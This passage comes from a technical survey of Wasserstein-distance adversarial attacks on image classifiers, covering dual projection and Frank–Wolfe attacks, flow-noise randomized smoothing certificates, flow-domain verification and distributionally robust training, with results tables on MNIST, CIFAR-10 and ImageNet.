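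For example, suppose a pixel holds 1 unit of brightness, and after the gradient step its row is (0.9, 0.7), with 0.9 to stay and 0.7 to move next door. The nearest row that sums to 1 is (0.6, 0.4), which has a transport cost of 0.4, but the budget is 0.2. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 from the second entry gives (0.9, 0.2). The nearest valid row is then (0.85, 0.15), which leaves some of the budget unused. A penalty of 0.25 leads to a transport cost of 0.275, which exceeds the budget. The algorithm repeatedly halves the interval between a penalty that is too low and one that is too high, approaching 0.4, where the row is (0.8, 0.2) and the transport cost is exactly 0.2. In practice 15 halvings were enough, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 each halving took a fifth to a seventh as long as a round of projected Sinkhorn.

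Their other attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which avoids projection. In each round it treats the loss as a straight-line function of the plan, finds the permitted plan $\hat P$ that would raise this function most, and moves part of the way towards it:

$$P^{(t+1)}=(1-\eta_t)\,P^{(t)}+\eta_t\,\hat P,\qquad \eta_t=\frac{2}{t+1}.$$

The permitted plans form a convex set, so the blend is permitted too. $\hat P$ is difficult to find because, at the right transport penalty, moving a pixel's brightness next door may be exactly as good as keeping it, so the penalty alone doesn't determine how much to move. In a two-pixel example from Wu and colleagues, the correct plan moves half the brightness and uses the whole budget of 0.5, but a tiny rounding error would move all of it and use twice the budget. They break ties with a small entropy term. The term doesn't affect the speed of convergence here,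 so they can keep it very small. The Frank–Wolfe rounds were two to three times faster than dual projection rounds, and the attack was nearly as strong.

Neither method enforces the pixel range as it runs, so both finish with a separate correction, which weakens the attacks somewhat. On MNIST at radius 0.1, dual projection left 43% accuracy before the correction and 63% after it.

### Results of the stronger attacks

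Wu and colleagues ran all three methods on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Wong and colleagues had attacked. They also produced the first transport attacks on ImageNet photographs, using a 50-layer network. A full transport plan for one of these photographs, at 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, has billions of entries, but the 5×5 restriction reduces this to under four million. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Projected Sinkhorn was run at the lowest entropy weight that didn't cause numerical failure.

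| Test set and radius | No attack | Projected Sinkhorn | Dual projection | Frank–Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.9 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 94.8 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 94.8 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 72.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 72.0 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

At the entropy setting that Wong and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, projected Sinkhorn did even worse, leaving the network's accuracy at 85.7% at radius 0.005. In 2019 the same attack needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce this network's accuracy to 3%, and dual projection came close to that at a twentieth of the radius. The ImageNet figures are rough because they come from only 100 photographs, but the gap between 38% and 7% is too large to be due to chance.

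The two 2020 papers do not compare their attacks. MNIST allows a rough comparison because its images have a single channel and the radii convert directly. Hu and colleagues' attack left the network trained by Wong and colleagues with 39% accuracy at a radius of 0.13, while dual projection left it with 1.1% at 0.1. The two groups may not have used the same digits, but the difference suggests that removing the entropy error matters more than choosing better steps.

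### Image-shaped changes

Wong and colleagues noticed that their attack's changes followed the outlines of the objects in a picture, whereas ℓ∞ attacks also scattered changes over the background. They presented this as a property of the Wasserstein distance, but Wu and colleagues attributed it to the entropy term. A strong entropy term spreads each pixel's brightness almost evenly across that pixel and its neighbours. In a flat region these flows cancel out, but at an edge more brightness flows from the bright side to the dark side than back, so the overall change outlines the edges.

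To check this, they increased the entropy term in the Frank–Wolfe attack, and the outlines appeared. With little or no entropy, both of their attacks moved brightness at only a few scattered pixels. This weakens one argument for the image ball as a model of natural changes, since its most damaging images don't visibly follow the content of the original.

### Training on stronger attacks

A stronger attack can also produce better training pictures. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Frank–Wolfe attacks at a radius of 0.005. Under the most damaging of the three attacks at that radius, it kept 56.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for the network that Wong and colleagues trained. The improvement did not lower accuracy on unaltered pictures, which was about 82% for both networks.

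On MNIST the difference was far larger. At a radius of 0.5, the network trained with Frank–Wolfe kept 59.7% accuracy, compared with 0.6% for the older network. The older network was even more fragile than one with no adversarial training. Under dual projection at radius 0.1, its accuracy was 1.1%, compared with 63.4% for the ordinary network. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to the weak attack, learning to resist only the images that attack produced. Training with the stronger attack also has limits, since it collapsed on MNIST when they raised the radius to 0.4 or 0.5.

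Hu and colleagues also retrained with their own attack, at radii that grew from 0.1 to 10. The resulting MNIST network kept 81% accuracy at a radius of 0.13 and 41% at 0.51. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 52% at the entry of 100 and 43% from 200 to 1,600. An eightfold larger ball contains many more pictures, so the attack probably got stuck, and the network may be much less robust than 43% suggests. Wu and colleagues report a clearer case of the same problem. Against the older MNIST network, accuracy under their Frank–Wolfe attack rose from 5% to 40% as the radius grew, which is impossible for a perfect search. They blame the final pixel-range correction, because accuracy fell steadily without it.

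### Accuracy under everyday changes

Hu and colleagues also tested an ordinary network and their transport-trained one on the shifts, rotations and blurs whose transport distances they had measured. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 92.8 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Shift by 5% of the width | 97.8 | 91.2 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
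| Shift by 10% | 85.8 | 82.3 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Shift by 20% | 48.3 | 49.3 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation by 5° | 98.5 | 91.0 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
| Rotation by 10° | 97.7 | 88.7 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation by 20° | 91.9 | 79.1 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur 3 pixels wide | 98.6 | 88.0 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur 5 pixels wide | 93.1 | 75.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur 7 pixels wide | 62.4 | 58.4 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

Training clearly improved accuracy only on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, where accuracy under the mildest blur nearly doubled. Accuracy also rose by 6.5 points under the largest rotation on CIFAR-10 and by one point under the largest shift on MNIST. In every other case the trained network did worse than the ordinary one, partly because it is less accurate on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10, for instance, a rotation of 10° lowers the ordinary network's accuracy by 8 points and the trained network's by only 3, but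 the trained network is still less accurate.

Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that adversarial training protects only a small radius, so a better defence might also cover everyday changes. The other is that the ball is hard to defend because it allows so many kinds of change besides smooth, natural ones. If a developer knows which changes to expect, training directly on rotated or shifted pictures works well.

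The 5×5 restriction probably also contributes. It limits any shift to two pixels, while a shift of 20% is more than five pixels on MNIST and more than six on CIFAR-10, so the attack used for training could never have produced such a picture. The entropy term, which Hu and colleagues kept in their projection, may also help explain the success with blur. If it spreads brightness to neighbouring pixels, as Wu and colleagues found, the network was in effect training on slightly blurred pictures. This doesn't explain why robustness to blur didn't improve on MNIST, where the ordinary network already coped well with mild blurring.

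### Attacks since 2020

Later work has mostly changed the setting of the attack. In 2021 Wegel and colleagues ran projected gradient descent in the flow domain, which describes a change to an image by how much brightness moves between neighbouring pixels. In this domain the transport limit becomes a limit on the total flow, and an ordinary convex solver can do the projection. In first experiments their attack was about 160 times faster per picture than the 2019 attack, but it needed changes about 1.2 times larger to fool the network. They did not compare it with the stronger 2020 attacks.

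Subramanyam reports an attack that breaks the MNIST test set in 3.2 minutes, where Hu and colleagues' attack takes 43, and that reduces both groups' trained CIFAR-10 networks to below 1% accuracy. But it uses unbalanced transport, so its images may lie outside the repaired ball at any comparable radius. *Internal Wasserstein Distance for Adversarial Attack and Defense* argues that the earlier attacks may produce too little variety, and replaces the distance with a different one. Wang and colleagues' 2023 time-series attack splits the projection into two steps.

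*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) also used dual projection to test CIFAR-10 networks trained against norm-ball attacks. It counted an image as correct only if the network withstood both this attack and the norm attack used in its training. A network trained on an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 kept 45.8% accuracy at a transport radius of 0.007 and 31.8% at 0.01. One trained on an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 kept 26.0% and 16.6% at the same radii. Penalizing the largest difference between the network's outputs for any two images in the norm ball during training raised the ℓ2 network's accuracy at 0.01 to 47.6%.

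These figures make it doubtful that training on transport attacks adds much. The network that Wu and colleagues trained with Frank–Wolfe lost about 5 points of accuracy for every 0.001 increase in radius, falling to 56.8% at 0.005. If that decline continued, its accuracy would be about 47% at 0.007, almost the same as that of the network trained only on an ℓ2 ball.

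## Certificates for a single image

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate rules this out for one image by proof. If a classifier $F$ gives the picture $x$ the label $c$, a certificate of radius $r$ establishes that

$$F(x')=c\quad\text{for every picture }x'\text{ with }W(x,x')\le r .$$

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this kind of condition the natural formalization of robustness, but notes that checking it directly is intractable for modern networks because the allowed changes form a continuous, high-dimensional set. Most provers therefore check a stricter condition that is easier to compute. Wegel and colleagues call a prover complete if it always finds a proof when one exists. An incomplete prover may fail to find a proof for a safe image, so the radius it reports is a lower limit on the true safe radius. Certified accuracy at radius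 $r$ is the share of test images classified correctly and proved stable out to $r$. It is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy at that radius, and attacks give an upper limit.

### Why pixel ranges fail

Many provers for norm balls use intervals. They start from the range of values each pixel can take, calculate the range of each unit in the network's first layer, and continue layer by layer to the output. The label is safe if its lowest possible score is above the highest possible score of every other label. For an ℓ∞ ball, the starting ranges are exact because the ball allows every combination of pixel values within them.

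Wong and colleagues tried to extend such provers to the image ball. A simplified version of their Sinkhorn algorithm can do one part of the calculation, which is finding the largest value of a linear function over the ball. But starting from a separate range for each pixel does not work for this ball. For a digit with a total brightness of 100, a radius of 0.1 lets an adversary black out any one pixel or fill any black pixel within ten pixels of a white one. Nearly every pixel can therefore take any value from 0 to 1, and a prover that starts from separate ranges has to allow all of these changes at once. It would have to prove that an almost entirely black picture, an almost entirely white one and every other digit all get the same label.

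Existing ℓ∞ certificates imply robustness to transport, but only within a very small radius. Moving brightness within transport radius $r$ changes any one pixel by at most $r$ times the image's total brightness. Wong and colleagues tested an MNIST network with proven robustness to changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel. For a digit with a total brightness of 100, this proves robustness only to a transport radius of 0.1/100 = 0.001.

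### Flows between neighbouring pixels

Levine and Feizi avoid pixel ranges by describing a change to an image through the brightness that crosses each border between two adjacent pixels. Let $v_{i,j}$ be the amount that passes down from pixel $(i,j)$ to the one below, and $h_{i,j}$ the amount that passes to the one on its right. A negative number means movement the other way, and nothing crosses the picture's outer edge. The new picture is

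$$x'_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+v_{i-1,j}-v_{i,j}+h_{i,j-1}-h_{i,j}.$$

The list of these numbers is a flow, $\delta$, and the set of all flows is the flow domain. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels and 1,512 borders between them, so its flow has 1,512 entries, while a full transport plan has 614,656. Every flow keeps the total brightness the same, because whatever leaves one pixel enters another.

The certificate rests on a theorem about the least total flow. If $\Delta(x,\delta)$ is the picture that results from applying the flow $\delta$ to $x$, then

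$$W(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\;\Delta(x,\delta)=x'}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1 ,$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute flows and $W$ uses city-block distance between pixels. To see why, consider brightness that a transport plan sends three columns across and two rows down. It can get there by crossing five borders, so it adds five times its amount to the total flow, exactly its city-block cost. Flows in opposite directions across the same border cancel, so the total flow is never more than the plan's cost. Conversely, following the brightness across the borders gives a transport plan that costs no more than the total flow. Levine and Feizi take most of this result from Ling and Okada, who used it in 2007 to compute transport distances faster.

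In a single row of pixels, the running totals that gave the distance earlier also give the flow. Suppose the row (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0) changes to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). The running totals are 0.5, 0.7, 1, 1 before and 0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 1 after. Subtracting the second list from the first gives 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0. So 0.1 moves right across the first border, left across the second and right across the third. The second pixel receives 0.1 from each side and rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The total flow is 0.3, which is also the Wasserstein distance.

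If the pixels form a single row, only one flow turns one given picture into another, but a two-dimensional picture allows infinitely many. For example, brightness can circulate around a square of four pixels, with 0.1 crossing each of the four borders, which adds 0.4 to the total flow and leaves the picture unchanged. The theorem therefore refers to the smallest flow, and the proof below only requires that some flow of length $r$ or less exists.

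### Noise on the flows

Randomized smoothing classifies an image by having a network label many noisy copies of it and returning the most common label. To make each copy, Levine and Feizi draw a random flow across every border between adjacent pixels and apply all these flows to the image. The method doesn't require solving a transport problem. The noisy copies can contain negative pixel values, so they train the network on images with the same kind of noise.

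Suppose an adversary changes $x$ to $x'$, and let $\delta^*$ be the smallest flow between them. Adding random flows to $x'$ is the same as shifting them all by $\delta^*$ and then adding them to $x$. So the attack is equivalent to moving the centre of the noise by at most $r$, measured as a sum of absolute values. Laplace noise suits this measure because its density falls exponentially with distance from the centre, in proportion to $e^{-\sqrt2|z|/\sigma}$ for standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the centre by $r$ therefore changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\sqrt2 r/\sigma}$.

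Let $p$ be the winning label's share of the vote on the original image. On the altered image, its share is at least $p\,e^{-\sqrt2 r/\sigma}$, and the other labels together have at most $(1-p)\,e^{\sqrt2 r/\sigma}$. The winner cannot change while the first quantity is at least as large as the second, that is, while

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,r/\sigma}.$$

This gives a city-block radius of $\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ converts it to a radius for straight-line distance, the one used in the attacks:

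$$r=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.01 and the winner has 99.5% of the vote, the odds are 199 to 1, their logarithm is 5.29, and the radius is about 0.0132.

Computing the vote exactly would require infinitely many noisy copies. Levine and Feizi use 1,000 copies to guess the winning label and another 10,000 to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on its true share. They use this bound as $p$, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. The certificate covers only the vote, not the underlying network. For colour images, they add independent flow noise to each channel, and the same theorem holds as long as the adversary does not move brightness between channels.

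### Certified radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Levine and Feizi compared flow noise with Laplace noise added separately to each pixel. A transport distance of $r$ limits the summed pixel change to $2r$, so pixel noise also gives a transport certificate with radius $\frac{\sigma}{4\sqrt2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The median certified radius in the table is the largest radius at which at least half of the test digits have a certificate for the correct label. Accuracies are percentages.

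| MNIST noise level σ | Flow noise: accuracy of one noisy copy | Flow noise: accuracy of the vote | Flow noise: median radius | Pixel noise: accuracy of one noisy copy | Pixel noise: accuracy of the vote | Pixel noise: median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 0.0101 | 97.5 | 98.9 | 0.0062 |
| 0.01 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 0.0132 | 89.3 | 97.4 | 0.0053 |
| 0.02 | 79.7 | 94.0 | 0.0095 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 0.0030 |
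| 0.05 | 43.7 | 74.2 | 0 | 33.8 | 61.4 | 0 |

The best median radius for flow noise, 0.0132, is over twice the best for pixel noise, 0.0062. More noise increases the radius through the factor $\sigma$ but also makes the vote less decisive, so an intermediate noise level works best. At a noise level of 0.05, the vote is still right for 74% of the digits, but the median radius is zero because the correct label often wins with less than half of the votes, and the formula then gives no certificate.

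The radii are small in absolute terms. In a digit whose brightness adds up to 100 white pixels, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving the brightness of about one and a third white pixels by one pixel. On CIFAR-10 the best median radius was 0.000223, at a noise level of 0.0002, where the vote was 77.6% accurate. In a colour picture with 3,072 values that average one half, this radius covers moving about a third of one fully bright value to the next pixel. Levine and Feizi point out that the unprotected CIFAR-10 network is also much easier to attack than the MNIST one.

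### Perimeter against area

For the same noise level and the same vote, the flow formula gives a radius only √2 times larger than the pixel formula. The rest of the improvement comes from better votes, because the network recognizes digits more easily under flow noise. Levine and Feizi explain this with a square patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels whose total brightness matters for the label, perhaps because it shows whether part of a digit passes through that region. Pixel noise adds $k^2$ independent errors to this total, so the variance is $k^2\sigma^2$. Flow noise across a border inside the patch moves brightness between two of its pixels, which leaves the total unchanged. Only noise across the $4k$ borders around the patch's edge changes the total, so the variance is $4k\sigma^2$.

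The two variances are equal for a patch four pixels wide. For smaller patches, flow noise has the larger variance. A single pixel has four borders, so its variance is four times as high as under pixel noise. In a digit whose pixel values sum to 100, full white is 0.01 of the total, so at $\sigma=0.01$ the noise in a single pixel has a standard deviation of twice full white. The network still labels 95% of these pictures correctly, so it evidently relies on regions more than four pixels wide, where flow noise has the smaller variance. For a region 14 pixels wide, the variance under flow noise is less than a third of that under pixel noise.

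### Certified and observed robustness

Levine and Feizi tested the voting classifier's robustness in practice with the 2019 attack of Wong and colleagues. Vote counts give no useful gradient, so they followed the gradient of the network's average scores over 128 noisy copies. After each step, they took the full vote with 10,000 copies and counted an abstention as a successful attack. On MNIST, the median radius the classifier withstood was about a hundred times the median certified radius.

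This gap is partly due to the weakness of the attack, but even a roughly threefold improvement, like the one Hu and colleagues achieved on MNIST, would leave a gap of about thirtyfold. The early comparison with adversarial training is also out of date, because the network that Wong and colleagues trained later proved fragile under stronger attacks. In that comparison, the voting classifier did better than the network at small radii and worse at large ones.

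The certificate itself explains much of the rest. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the 95% lower confidence limit on the vote share is only 99.97%. With $\sigma=0.01$, the formula then gives a radius of 0.020, so no digit can have a larger certificate at that noise level, however robust the classifier is. At $\sigma=0.005$ the maximum is 0.0101, which is also the median in the table. At least half of the digits must therefore have had unanimous votes, and their certificates could have been larger with a larger number of noisy copies. For a unanimous vote to give a radius of 0.1, the noise level would have to be about 0.05, where the median radius has already fallen to zero.

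The step from votes to radius also loses a lot. At the limit of 0.0132 in the worked example, the argument says that the winning label may fall to 7% of the vote and that all other labels together may rise to 7%. Both cannot happen at once, because the shares add up to 100%. If the others have at most 7%, the winner still has at least 93%. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) gives a sharper bound for Laplace noise that takes this into account. Applied to flows, it keeps the label safe until the others could reach half of the vote:

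$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

For $\sigma=0.01$ and a vote of 99.5%, this gives 0.023. The MNIST median would rise by about three quarters with the same network and votes, and the CIFAR-10 median from 0.000223 to about 0.00038. The looser bound came from differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published statistic. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, reports that worst-case analyses have done better than bounds of this type.

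Even a sharp bound of this kind uses little of what is known about the classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that, for Gaussian noise, the guarantee depends only on the vote, the noise level and the radius. It therefore has to hold for the most fragile classifier that could have produced the same vote, and a trained network is usually much less fragile than that.

Wang and colleagues applied the same method to heart recordings in 2023, still with the looser bound. At a noise level of 0.01, they could certify every recording in their tests for radii below 0.01, and their curves of certified accuracy keep falling until about 0.1. But they averaged only 100 noisy copies per recording. Even if all 100 agree, the 95% confidence limit is 97%, which supports a radius of about 0.012. The certificates beyond that radius therefore treat the sample average as exact. In a separate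 test on altered recordings that had fooled the network, smoothing recovered some of the correct labels when the changes were small. It offered no reasonable defence at distances of about 0.06, although the changes were still hard to see.

### Flows as the network's input

Wegel and colleagues use the flow domain without noise or voting. They start from a fixed reference picture $R$ and describe every image by a flow that turns $R$ into it. Applying a flow only adds and subtracts, so they can write the result as $R+A\delta$, where the matrix $A$ records which two pixels each border separates. If the network's first layer calculates $W_1x+b_1$, it can take the flow as its input instead:

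$$W_1(R+A\delta)+b_1=(W_1A)\,\delta+(W_1R+b_1).$$

This is an ordinary first layer with new weights and a new bias, and the rest of the network stays the same. An existing prover for ℓ1 balls can then check all flows within ℓ1 distance $r$ of the image's own flow. By the theorem above, these include a flow for every image within transport distance $r$, so a proof that covers the flows also covers those images.

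Each entry of the new weight matrix $W_1A$ is the difference between a unit's weights on two adjacent pixels. If the weights are 0.5 and −0.3, moving 0.01 of the brightness across that border changes the unit by 0.008. Within radius $r$, an adversary can change the unit by at most $r$ times its largest such difference. This range is narrow because it applies the transport budget to all pixels together, while separate pixel ranges allow the full budget at every pixel.

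The ℓ1 ball also contains flows that would take more brightness out of a pixel than it has. A prover that includes these flows may find a misclassified image with negative pixels and certify too small a radius. Wegel and colleagues exclude them with the condition $R+A\delta\ge0$. The remaining set is a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces, and takes longer to check than the ℓ1 ball. Without the condition, the best attack on a linear classifier sends all of the flow across a single border between two pixels, even if one of them is nearly black. In one example with a linear classifier, adding the condition made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger.

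The certified radius is exact only if the prover is complete and works on the polytope. It is then the city-block distance to the nearest image with another label, for images scaled so that their pixel values sum to 1. A complete prover for the full ℓ1 ball can still report too small a radius because the ball includes impossible flows, and an incomplete prover can do so on either set.

Wegel and colleagues tested FROWN, an incomplete prover, on a three-layer MNIST network. They tried six reference pictures on 100 digits: two of random noise, two with all the brightness in one pixel, and two digits. The average radius hardly changed, but the radii for individual digits varied considerably, and taking the largest of the six for each digit improved the results substantially. The variation is odd because the reference does not affect which pictures the prover has to cover. Whichever reference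 is used, the image's own flow leads to the image, and the flows around it lead to the same neighbours. The variation presumably comes from how FROWN searches for good bounds. Taking the largest radius is still valid because each radius is proven.

Wegel and colleagues plot these radii without tabulating them, but report that their certificates were about four times larger than those of a smoothed classifier whose underlying network had a similar accuracy, around 98%. In the 2019 results, that accuracy corresponds to a noise level of 0.005 and a median radius of 0.0101. If they used the same setting, their radii were around 0.04, or about three times the best smoothed median. Unlike the smoothed certificates, theirs apply to the network itself and carry no risk of sampling error. But provers like FROWN scale very badly with the number of layers, while smoothing treats the network as a black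 box and works at any depth. Wegel and colleagues do not claim that their guarantees are better in general.

### Newer smoothing methods

None of the post-2019 smoothing methods discussed here has been carried over to flows. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) returns to ordinary pixel changes and mentions transport attacks only in a footnote. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification nearly tenfold with Laplace and uniform noise, and reports its results as plain ℓ1 radii.

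Some of these advances would transfer easily. The 2021 paper describes an earlier theorem for uniform noise that holds for any classifier with numerical inputs, including flows. For a straight-line radius, it would give $\sqrt6\,\sigma\,(p-\tfrac12)$. With a vote of 99.5% and $\sigma=0.01$, this is 0.012, slightly less than the 2019 formula for Laplace noise gives. With a vote of 70% and $\sigma=0.05$, it is 0.024, more than twice the Laplace value. Uniform noise could help at the high noise levels where the Laplace certificates fail, if the votes were as high as with Laplace noise.

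The main advance of the 2021 paper is harder to transfer to flows. Its splitting noise cuts the range of each pixel at a random point and replaces the pixel's value with the middle of the part it falls in. The cuts for different pixels can depend on each other, so the method can run through every possible case and calculate the vote exactly. But many flows can represent the same picture. Two flows that differ only by a circulation could fall on different sides of a cut, so the same picture could get two different votes. Added noise avoids this problem because it acts on the picture itself. The problem also does not arise for heart recordings, because each is a single row of values and has only one flow.

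Delattre and colleagues group unlikely labels together to get tighter confidence limits on the votes. This only involves counting, so it would work for flow noise without new theory. They also account for how sharply the network's output can change near the image, and argue that ignoring this explains part of the gap between certified and observed robustness. They can only estimate that sharpness, so the larger radii they get from it are approximations rather than certificates.

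On CIFAR-10, the 2021 method gives larger transport certificates than flow noise, even though it works on pixels. It certifies 51% of the test pictures against any summed pixel change of up to 2. In a picture whose pixel values sum to 1,536, transport within a radius of 2/(2 × 1,536) = 0.00065 cannot exceed that change. This radius is about three times the 2019 median of 0.000223, and well above the 0.00038 that the sharper Laplace bound would give. The experiments differ in their training and in how they count votes, so the comparison doesn't show that pixel noise is better than flow noise, but the 2019 figures do understate what smoothing can now prove about transport attacks on colour photographs.

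## The ball around a data distribution

Each certificate in the previous section covers one image. A developer may instead want to know how accurate a classifier will remain overall if its images start to come from a slightly different source. The adversary then chooses a new distribution of images, and succeeds by lowering the classifier's average performance on it.

### An adversary who chooses the data

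Let $P$ be a distribution of labelled images, and write $z=(x,y)$ for an image $x$ with its label $y$. The distribution ball of order $p$ and radius $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal B_p(P,\varepsilon)=\{Q:W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon\},\qquad W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

Here $Q$ is the new distribution, $\pi$ is a transport plan from $P$ to $Q$, $d(z,z')$ is the ground cost of replacing $z$ with $z'$, and $\mathbb E_\pi$ is the average over the plan. At order 1, this is the transport formula from the first section, where each place is now a whole image. The adversary looks for the distribution in the ball that gives the highest average loss. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this highest average is the worst-case error rate, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that rate.

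Training needs a smoother loss, usually cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Cross-entropy can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. With ten labels, a classifier that always gives the correct label just over 10% and every other label just under 10% is always right, but its loss is about 2.3. A classifier that splits its probability almost evenly between the correct label and one wrong label, slightly favoring the wrong one, is always wrong, but its loss is only about 0.7. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025, since retitled *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*) proves that the worst-case loss always ranks classifiers by worst-case error only if the loss is a positive multiple of the error, plus a constant that may depend on the label.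 The paper also reports that, of two published CIFAR-10 networks, the one that was more accurate under attack had the higher cross-entropy.

### The centre and the radius

The natural centre of the ball is the distribution that generates the images, but nobody knows it. Researchers use a sample instead, normally the training set for training and the test set for evaluation. A result for a ball around a sample extends to unseen images if the ball is large enough to contain the distribution that generates the images.

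The radius needed depends on the dimension $d$ of the data. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, trace the basic result to Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2018), whose guarantee uses a radius that shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$ for a sample of size $n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so halving this radius would take $2^{3072}$ times as many images, a number with 925 digits. For simpler models, such as linear ones, later guarantees need only a radius of order $n^{-1/2}$.

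In most of these results the radius goes to zero as the sample grows. The ball then protects against an unrepresentative sample, not against a change in the source of the images. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, having more training images from the old scanner doesn't make the two scanners more alike. Li and colleagues therefore study a model trained on one distribution and used on another. They bound its extra loss, compared with the best model for the new distribution, by a sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the distance between the new distribution and the nearest distribution in the ball, so it falls as the radius grows. The second is the loss due to the model's extra caution, which rises with the radius. The third doesn't depend on the radius. The bound is useful to a developer who knows roughly how large a shift to expect but not its direction, because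 the developer can set the radius to the size of the shift.

### The ground cost and the labels

The ground cost between two images with the same label is usually a norm of their difference, such as the ℓ∞ norm, and the cost is infinite if their labels differ. Bai and colleagues describe the choice of norm as flexibility across pixels and the order $p$ as flexibility across images. Other costs would also work, including the pixel transport distance from the earlier sections.

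Because no image can change its label, each label's share of the data is fixed. If a tenth of the test images show cats, then a tenth of the images in every distribution in the ball show cats. If a disease is twice as common at a clinic as in the training data, the clinic's data therefore lies outside the ball at any radius, even if its scans for each label look exactly like those in the training data.

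### The order

The order determines how much the adversary can gain by leaving some images alone and moving others further. Suppose that every image lies at a distance of $4\varepsilon$ from the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. If the adversary moves a share $s$ of the data to the boundary and leaves the rest in place, the Wasserstein distance is

$$\big(s\,(4\varepsilon)^p\big)^{1/p}=4\varepsilon\,s^{1/p}.$$

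This stays within the radius as long as $s\le 4^{-p}$. The adversary can therefore cause errors on 25% of the data at order 1 and on 6.25% at order 2. At order infinity, the distance is the largest movement of any image, so the adversary can't cause any errors.

With a norm as the ground cost, order infinity gives the usual fixed budget per image. Every image may move by up to $\varepsilon$, and one image's unused budget can't be transferred to another. Lowering the order at the same radius enlarges the ball, so the order-1 ball contains the order-2 ball, which contains the order-infinity ball.

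At finite orders, a few images can move so far that they show something else, while keeping their labels. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so at order 1 and radius 8/255 the adversary can replace 3.1% (8/255) of the data with any images, such as pictures of dogs that still have the label "cat". Even a perfect classifier would be marked wrong on these, so its robust accuracy cannot exceed 96.9%. At order 2 and the same radius, the adversary can replace only 0.1% of the data in this way.

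### A price on movement

Searching over all distributions in the ball looks hopeless, but a duality formula reduces it to a separate search for each image and one extra number. Under mild conditions,

$$\sup_{Q\in\mathcal B_p(P,\varepsilon)}\mathbb E_Q[\ell]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'}\big(\ell(x',y)-\lambda\lVert x'-x\rVert^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

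The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily movement is penalized. For each image, the adversary chooses the altered version with the highest loss after subtracting the penalty for moving there. The term $\lambda\varepsilon^p$ then adds back the penalty for the whole budget.

For every $\lambda \ge 0$, the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. To see this, take any distribution in the ball and write its average loss as the average penalized loss (the loss minus the penalty for moving the images) plus the average penalty. The average penalized loss is at most the average of the largest penalized losses for the separate images, and the average penalty is at most $\lambda\varepsilon^p$. The harder part of the theorem is that the two sides are equal at the $\lambda$ that minimizes the right-hand side.

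In the example with every image at distance $4\varepsilon$, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. At order 1, an image contributes 0 if it stays and $1-4\lambda\varepsilon$ if it moves to the boundary. When $\lambda=1/(4\varepsilon)$, both contributions are 0 and the formula gives $\lambda\varepsilon=1/4$, the same 25% as before. If $\lambda$ is smaller, every image moves and the total is $1-3\lambda\varepsilon$, which is more than 1/4. If $\lambda$ is larger, no image moves and the total is $\lambda\varepsilon$, which is also more than 1/4.

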